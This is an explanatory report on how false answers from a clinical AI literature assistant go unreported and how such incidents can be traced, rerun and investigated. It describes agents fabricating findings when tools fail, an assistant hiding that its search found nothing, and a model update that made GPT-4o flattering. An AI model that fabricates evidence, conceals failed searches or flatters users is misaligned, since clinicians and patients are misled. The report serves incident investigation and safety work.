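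When a high-risk AI system is itself a medical device, Article 73 of the EU AI Act will require its provider to report only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, because the medical device rules already cover harm to health.

A tool that answers general questions about drugs from published literature may not be a medical device in the EU, and the AI Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include it. The vendor might then have no duty to report the patient's liver failure under either medical device law or the AI Act. If the tool used the patient's own test results to advise on treatment, it would probably be a device, and the vendor would have to report the liver failure.

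### Why most false answers leave no report

Three things have to happen before a false answer produces an incident report about harm. If *N* is the number of false answers, *h* the share that contribute to harm, *a* the share of those that somebody traces to the software, and *r* the share of traced cases that somebody reports, then:

reports = *N* × *h* × *a* × *r*

If 1% of 10,000 false answers contribute to harm, staff trace a tenth of those cases to the software, and they report a fifth of the cases they trace, there will be two reports. If ECRI's new network doubled the share of traced cases that hospitals report, there would be four, even though the software had not become worse. Reports are useful for learning what can go wrong, but a low count is a poor measure of how often it does.

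Tracing harm to the software is probably the hardest step. Duke-Margolis' *AI Safety in Health Systems* (2026) points out that patients and their families have typically been among the first to detect harm but often can't see the AI tools a hospital uses. Some patients in England caught scribes' errors because they could read the record or letter. The patient on drug X never saw the assistant's answer and would have no reason to suspect it existed.

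A false answer that someone catches usually harms nobody, so most mandatory reporting duties don't apply. For example, a pharmacist might read in an assistant's answer that three patients had liver failure on drug X, then open the cited paper and find that they were taking drug Y. Even if the assistant were legally a medical device, a US hospital would not have to report this error. The vendor might have to if the pharmacist told it about the error, because its duty includes malfunctions that could cause serious injury if they happened again. But the vendor could argue that the software had not malfunctioned, since its instructions warn that answers may contain errors.

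Correcting such mistakes also feels like ordinary work. In the trial at a children's emergency department, clinicians removed most of the unsupported additions from AI drafts with a few keystrokes each. Filling in an incident form for every deletion would have taken far longer. A more realistic way to collect these cases would be a button beside the answer that sends the vendor a copy labeled with the error, such as "wrong drug".

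If the assistant finds nothing on a drug and doesn't say so, the omission is even less likely to be reported, because there is no false sentence for anyone to notice. If it accurately summarizes the papers on drug Y but leaves out that it found nothing on drug X, every citation checks out, and the pharmacist may come away reassured. A button for flagging errors wouldn't help. The operator could find such answers by searching its logs for questions naming a drug that no retrieved passage mentioned, then checking whether the assistant disclosed this.

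## How an incident is recorded and investigated

An operator can search its logs only for what it stored. Suppose the fault in the FAERS tool also affects a pharmacist at a second hospital, who asks the same assistant about drug X and liver failure. The FAERS search again returns an empty list with a success status, and the literature search returns papers on drug Y. This time the assistant writes, "Three patients developed acute liver failure while taking drug X," and cites one of those papers. The pharmacist tells a doctor, who takes a patient off drug X. The patient's illness returns, and the hospital admits them. Five weeks after the assistant's answer, a colleague opens the cited paper and sees that the three patients were taking drug Y.

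### What a trace has to contain

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the records that investigators need from an AI agent: activity logs, system documentation, and information about its tools. The table adapts this list to a clinical assistant and adds details of the search.

| Item in the trace | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|
| The user's question and the earlier conversation | Did the pharmacist name drug X, or did an earlier message change the subject? |
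| Every search, including rewritten ones | Did the system look for X under a name that the database uses? |
| The version and date of the index | Could the index have contained anything about X? |
| The returned passages, with their order and scores | What evidence did the model receive? |
| Each tool's full reply, including its status | Did the search fail, find nothing, or find something that the model left out? |
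| The instructions to the model | Did they demand an answer, or allow "I found nothing"? |
| The model version and settings | Does a rerun test the same system? |
| The model's output before any further processing | Did the model write the error, or did other software introduce it? |
| What the user saw and did | Did the screen show the empty search? Did the pharmacist open the citation? |

The trace should hold the text of the passages as well as their identifiers, because the document an identifier points to can change. Ezell and colleagues also recommend keeping any reasoning that the model wrote before its answer, which might include an assumption that X and Y are interchangeable. But written reasoning doesn't always match how a model reached its output, so any cause it suggests still has to be tested.

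The last row is probably the easiest to overlook, since the vendor's servers may record what the assistant sent but not what appeared on the pharmacist's screen. Without a record of the screen, investigators can't tell whether a warning wasn't displayed or the pharmacist missed it.

### Privacy, retention and the law

A full trace can contain patient details from the clinician's question, and if it includes passages from a patient's record, it duplicates part of that record. Removing names helps, but an unusual medical history can still identify someone.

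Ezell and colleagues suggest storing complete logs for a limited period by default, and longer when an incident needs investigating or when the system does high-risk work. Incident reports would contain a redacted version, and investigators could request the rest. In 2025, according to the paper, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. Thirty days would be too short here, because nobody noticed the error for five weeks.

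Anthropic and OpenAI offer some customers agreements under which they store nothing unless the law requires it. Ezell and colleagues warn that a full investigation may then be impossible. The problem is easier to solve for a RAG system because the assistant's vendor assembles the prompt and receives the output, and can keep both even if the model's developer keeps neither. The hospital's contract should specify who stores the trace and for how long.

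The clearest legal duty to keep such logs is in the EU's AI Act. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks, monitor the system and detect substantial changes to it (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 12 Record-Keeping*). Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Organizations that use the systems have a similar six-month duty, according to Agent Liability EU's *Documenting AI agent risk management for compliance*. These duties start on the same delayed dates as the Act's reporting rules.

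These paragraphs of Article 12 give the purposes the logs must serve but don't specify their contents, so a provider might store each question and answer but omit the passages. A literature assistant is probably not a high-risk system under the Act, so the duties may not cover it. The US and the UK don't seem to have an equivalent law for AI logs. US health privacy rules require hospitals to record activity in systems that hold patient data, but a log of who opened a chart would not explain the answer about drug X.

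### Investigating the answer about drug X

The vendor first stops the automatic deletion of logs and copies the trace, the index, the instructions and the software. The hospital interviews the pharmacist and the doctor as soon as it can, because the trace can't show why they trusted the answer.

Investigators then list the answer's claims and compare each one with its cited passage, as in claim scoring. The cited passage doesn't support the claim about three patients on drug X, because those patients were taking Y. An unsupported claim can still be true, so the investigators also check X's label, its trials and FAERS. They search FAERS manually and find two reports of liver failure with X, but neither matches the three patients in the answer.

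Next, they follow the trace from the search to the output. The agent had searched FAERS for X's brand name, but the tool accepts only generic names, so it returned an empty list marked as a success. The literature index was older than the drug, and all sixteen passages were about Y. The system therefore missed the evidence on X, misused the evidence on Y, and did not report that it had found nothing on X.

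The investigators rerun the question to find out how each of the three failures affected the answer. They replay the recorded passages and tool replies, since a live search might return something different. They also have to reproduce the fault exactly, because agents respond differently to different faults. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents fabricated in 38.3% of runs when a tool returned truncated but plausible data. When a tool denied them permission, they honestly reported the failure in 78.1% of runs. An investigator who simulated the FAERS fault by blocking access to the database might see an honest answer and wrongly conclude that the assistant was safe.

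A single rerun may not reproduce an error, because the model's output varies. In Sethi and colleagues' main test, 8.1% of responses were dishonest when an empty result was marked as a success. If a particular question had that error rate, one rerun would miss the error about 92% of the time, and investigators would need 36 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The investigators then change one element of the prompt at a time and keep the rest identical, as Gonehal and colleagues did when they removed the evidence. The table gives invented results for 50 runs of each version.

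| Change | Cases on Y attributed to X | Invented figure | False "no reports" | None of these errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 | 9 | 23 |
| Remove the passages on Y | 0 | 16 | 11 | 23 |
| Mark the FAERS search as failed | 17 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| Block claims whose source is about another drug | 0 | 0 | 10 | 40 |

Removing the passages on Y stops the misattribution, but the assistant then invents a rate of liver failure for X in 16 runs. Caruzzo and colleagues saw the same shift from misattribution to invention in real models. Marking the FAERS search as failed stops the false "no reports" claim but makes no clear difference to the misattribution. Blocking claims about the wrong drug stops the misattribution but makes no clear difference to the false "no reports" claim. The assistant therefore needs both repairs, which the investigators could not have learned from the original answer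 alone.

They may also be able to find where the invented figure came from. *What's in a Name?* (2026) examined 70 answers in which models had treated fictitious drugs as real, and about 79% contained information traceable to real drugs. The assistant's rate for X might match the published rate for a drug with a similar name. A match would suggest an origin but could be a coincidence.

### Finding the other affected answers

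The vendor now has to find out who else received a false answer. Searching the logs for "three patients" would miss most of the other false answers, because the same fault can produce different errors. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) reports that the system it tested misdescribed Monomil XL, a brand of the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate, in three ways. In one case the system implied that the product contained clopidogrel, in another that it was a calcium channel blocker, and in a third that it was an opioid.

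A better method is to search for the conditions that led to the error. The vendor could look for every FAERS search that used a brand name and returned nothing, and for every answer whose cited passages concern a different drug from the question. Caruzzo and colleagues report that a check like the second caught 98.7% of misattributed answers, and that 97.0% of the answers it flagged were misattributed.

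Through these searches, the investigators find the first hospital, where the assistant had written, "No reports of liver failure with drug X," and a patient with rising liver enzymes had stayed on the drug. The same fault had therefore contributed to one patient losing a treatment and another continuing one. Clinicians have to assess the harm in each case separately, including whether the doctor would have made the same decision without the assistant.

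The vendor then corrects the system and tells everyone who received an affected answer. It makes the tool convert brand names to generic ones, gives failed searches their own status, and blocks claims whose source is about the wrong drug. The retest should include the original question and questions about other new drugs. It should also include questions whose answers the testers have confirmed are absent from the system's documents, which *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) calls canaries. If the assistant gives a substantive answer to a canary, it must be using something other than those documents.

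By the 3/*n* rule, no errors in 50 reruns would still be consistent with an error rate of up to about 6%, so the retest needs more than 50 runs. The vendor should also retest questions that the assistant used to answer correctly, because the new check could block sound claims.

### Why "the model hallucinated" is not a finding

A useful finding for this case would read something like this:

> "The assistant searched FAERS for drug X's brand name. The search tool accepts only generic names, so it missed two reports, and it marked the empty result as a success. The literature index was older than drug X and returned only papers on drug Y. The model attributed three cases from one of those papers to drug X, and made the same error in 18 of 50 reruns. No software compared the drug in the claim with the drug in its source, and the screen showed neither the empty FAERS search nor the date of the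 index."

The description "the model hallucinated" is equally true of this answer, the invented rate and the false "no reports", although they need different repairs. It could also lead investigators to think that replacing the model would solve the problem, even though a new model would receive the same empty list and the same papers on Y.

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, the best of the four models fabricated in 5.5% of runs and the others in 19% to 26%. But the type of fault explained 1.6 times as much of the variation in fabrication as the choice of model did.

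Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of incidents into three groups. *System factors* are features of the design, such as the instructions and the missing check on drug names. *Contextual factors* are conditions of the particular task, such as the outdated index and the misleading status. *Cognitive errors* are visible mistakes in handling information, such as attributing Y's cases to X, and are the only causes that "the model hallucinated" covers. The term "cognitive errors" does not imply that the model has a humanlike mind.

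### Looking beyond the software

The finding above doesn't explain why the pharmacist passed the answer on without opening the paper. In England, investigators examine such questions using NHS England's Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF). Bevan Brittan's *PSIRF the road to more consistent implementation* (2025) notes that the framework was published in August 2022 and that NHS contracts require providers to follow it. Investigators under PSIRF try to learn how the whole system of work led to an event, and leave blame and legal liability to other processes.

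HSSIB teaches a tool for this called the Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety (SEIPS), which divides work into parts that can affect one another. The table applies it to the pharmacist's hospital, using invented findings.

| Part of the work | What investigators might find |
|---|---|
| People | Training covered how to write questions but did not mention that the index has a date. |
| Tasks | The pharmacist was covering two wards and had three minutes for the question. |
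| Tools | Opening a cited paper required a separate login. |
| Organization | The hospital chose the assistant after a demonstration that used only well-known drugs. |
| Physical surroundings | The pharmacist worked at a shared desk with frequent interruptions. |
| Outside influences | No rule required the vendor to display the date of the index. |

HSSIB's *Further learning* stresses that such a framework isn't enough on its own and that investigators have to gather data to fill it in. They could watch other pharmacists use the assistant and check how often they open its citations. If they rarely do, retraining one pharmacist would accomplish little.

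The method can produce a long list of factors without showing which ones mattered. Investigators can rerun the software with one change, but they can't test working conditions, such as a busy afternoon, in the same way. The table's findings are therefore less certain than those from the trace, though often easier to act on. Removing the separate login, for instance, would be sensible even if the login had played no part in this case. The method also takes skill and time. Clinical Services Journal's *Report highlights healthcare staff have welcomed shift* describes an HSSIB report that found NHS staff were positive about PSIRF but needed more resources and support to apply it consistently.

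One poor purchase can affect thousands of clinicians. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province approved 20 vendors of AI scribes. During selection, evaluators had compared the scribes' notes with two simulated consultations. Nine of the 20 scribes invented information, such as "no masses found", and 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.

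The province approved these vendors anyway. The accuracy of the notes counted for only 4% of the total score, and a vendor could score zero on it and still qualify. A vendor's presence in Ontario counted for 30%. Vendors also produced their notes without supervision, so they could have run the recordings several times and submitted the best result. Doctors received guidelines on reviewing the notes but did not have to confirm in the software that they had reviewed them. An investigator could not learn any of this from the trace of a single false note.

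Hospitals may not be able to make up for weak procurement themselves. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigated the software that NHS hospitals use to prescribe and administer medicines. Its *NHS hospitals shouldering digital prescribing safety risks* reports that many hospital trusts lack the resources, skills or support to assess the software's risks properly, and that they often learn about safety problems through informal networks. An assistant that answers the same question differently each time would be even harder to assess.

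### The best documented case

No completed public investigation of a false answer from a clinical language-model system appears to exist. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025), a news report, describes the best documented case. A healthy London man in his twenties received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening, although he did not have diabetes. His record contained a summary by Annie, a tool from Anima Health. He had gone to the hospital with tonsillitis, but the summary described chest pain, probable heart disease and type 2 diabetes, and gave doses for medicines. It gave the hospital's name as "Health Hospital" and its address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

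An NHS representative called the incident a "one-off case of human error". A staff member had noticed the mistakes and begun correcting them, but got distracted and saved the original version. Anima did not answer Nolan's questions.

"Human error", like "the model hallucinated", is an inadequate explanation because it doesn't explain why the tool produced a false summary or why the software let someone save the uncorrected version so easily. The address looks like sample text, which suggests at least two possible causes. The tool may have received an empty or unreadable document and written a typical hospital letter in its place without signalling a failure, or a demonstration letter may have got into the real system. These problems would need different repairs. The trace could show which one occurred, but nobody has published it.

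HSSIB's investigation of AI scribes may give a fuller account of such errors. According to HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*, the investigation will examine how the tools have contributed to harm and who is accountable for their safety, using an analysis method designed for AI systems. HSSIB expects to publish its report in summer 2027.

Investigations are lacking partly because few people report problems. The UK regulator received only five Yellow Card reports about AI voice tools in 12 months, according to figures from the health service magazine HSJ cited by Patient Safety Learning.

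### When the vendor changes the model first

If the assistant's vendor switches to a new model during the inquiry, the investigators can still compare the claims with the stored passages and read the tool's replies, because neither task requires the old model. But they can no longer measure how often the old system made the error or test which change would have prevented it.

Rerunning the question on the new model is still worthwhile because it shows whether current users are at risk, but it is poor evidence about the original cause. Even if the new model answered correctly in all 50 runs, the fault in the FAERS tool could remain and cause a false answer about another drug.

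Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep a log of changes for each version and, after serious incidents, give investigators secure access to the same model and software. A change log alone may not identify the cause. When an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model excessively flattering, OpenAI suggested that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had combined to cause the problem.

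If another company runs the model, the assistant's vendor may not control how long it stays available. The vendor could negotiate access to the old version until the inquiry ends, or use an open-weight model and keep a copy. It should also preserve the index. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends giving each version of a dataset a unique identifier, which would let investigators confirm that a rerun searched the same documents. If the vendor had added drug X's trials to the index since the incident, the assistant might answer correctly because of those trials rather than the new model.
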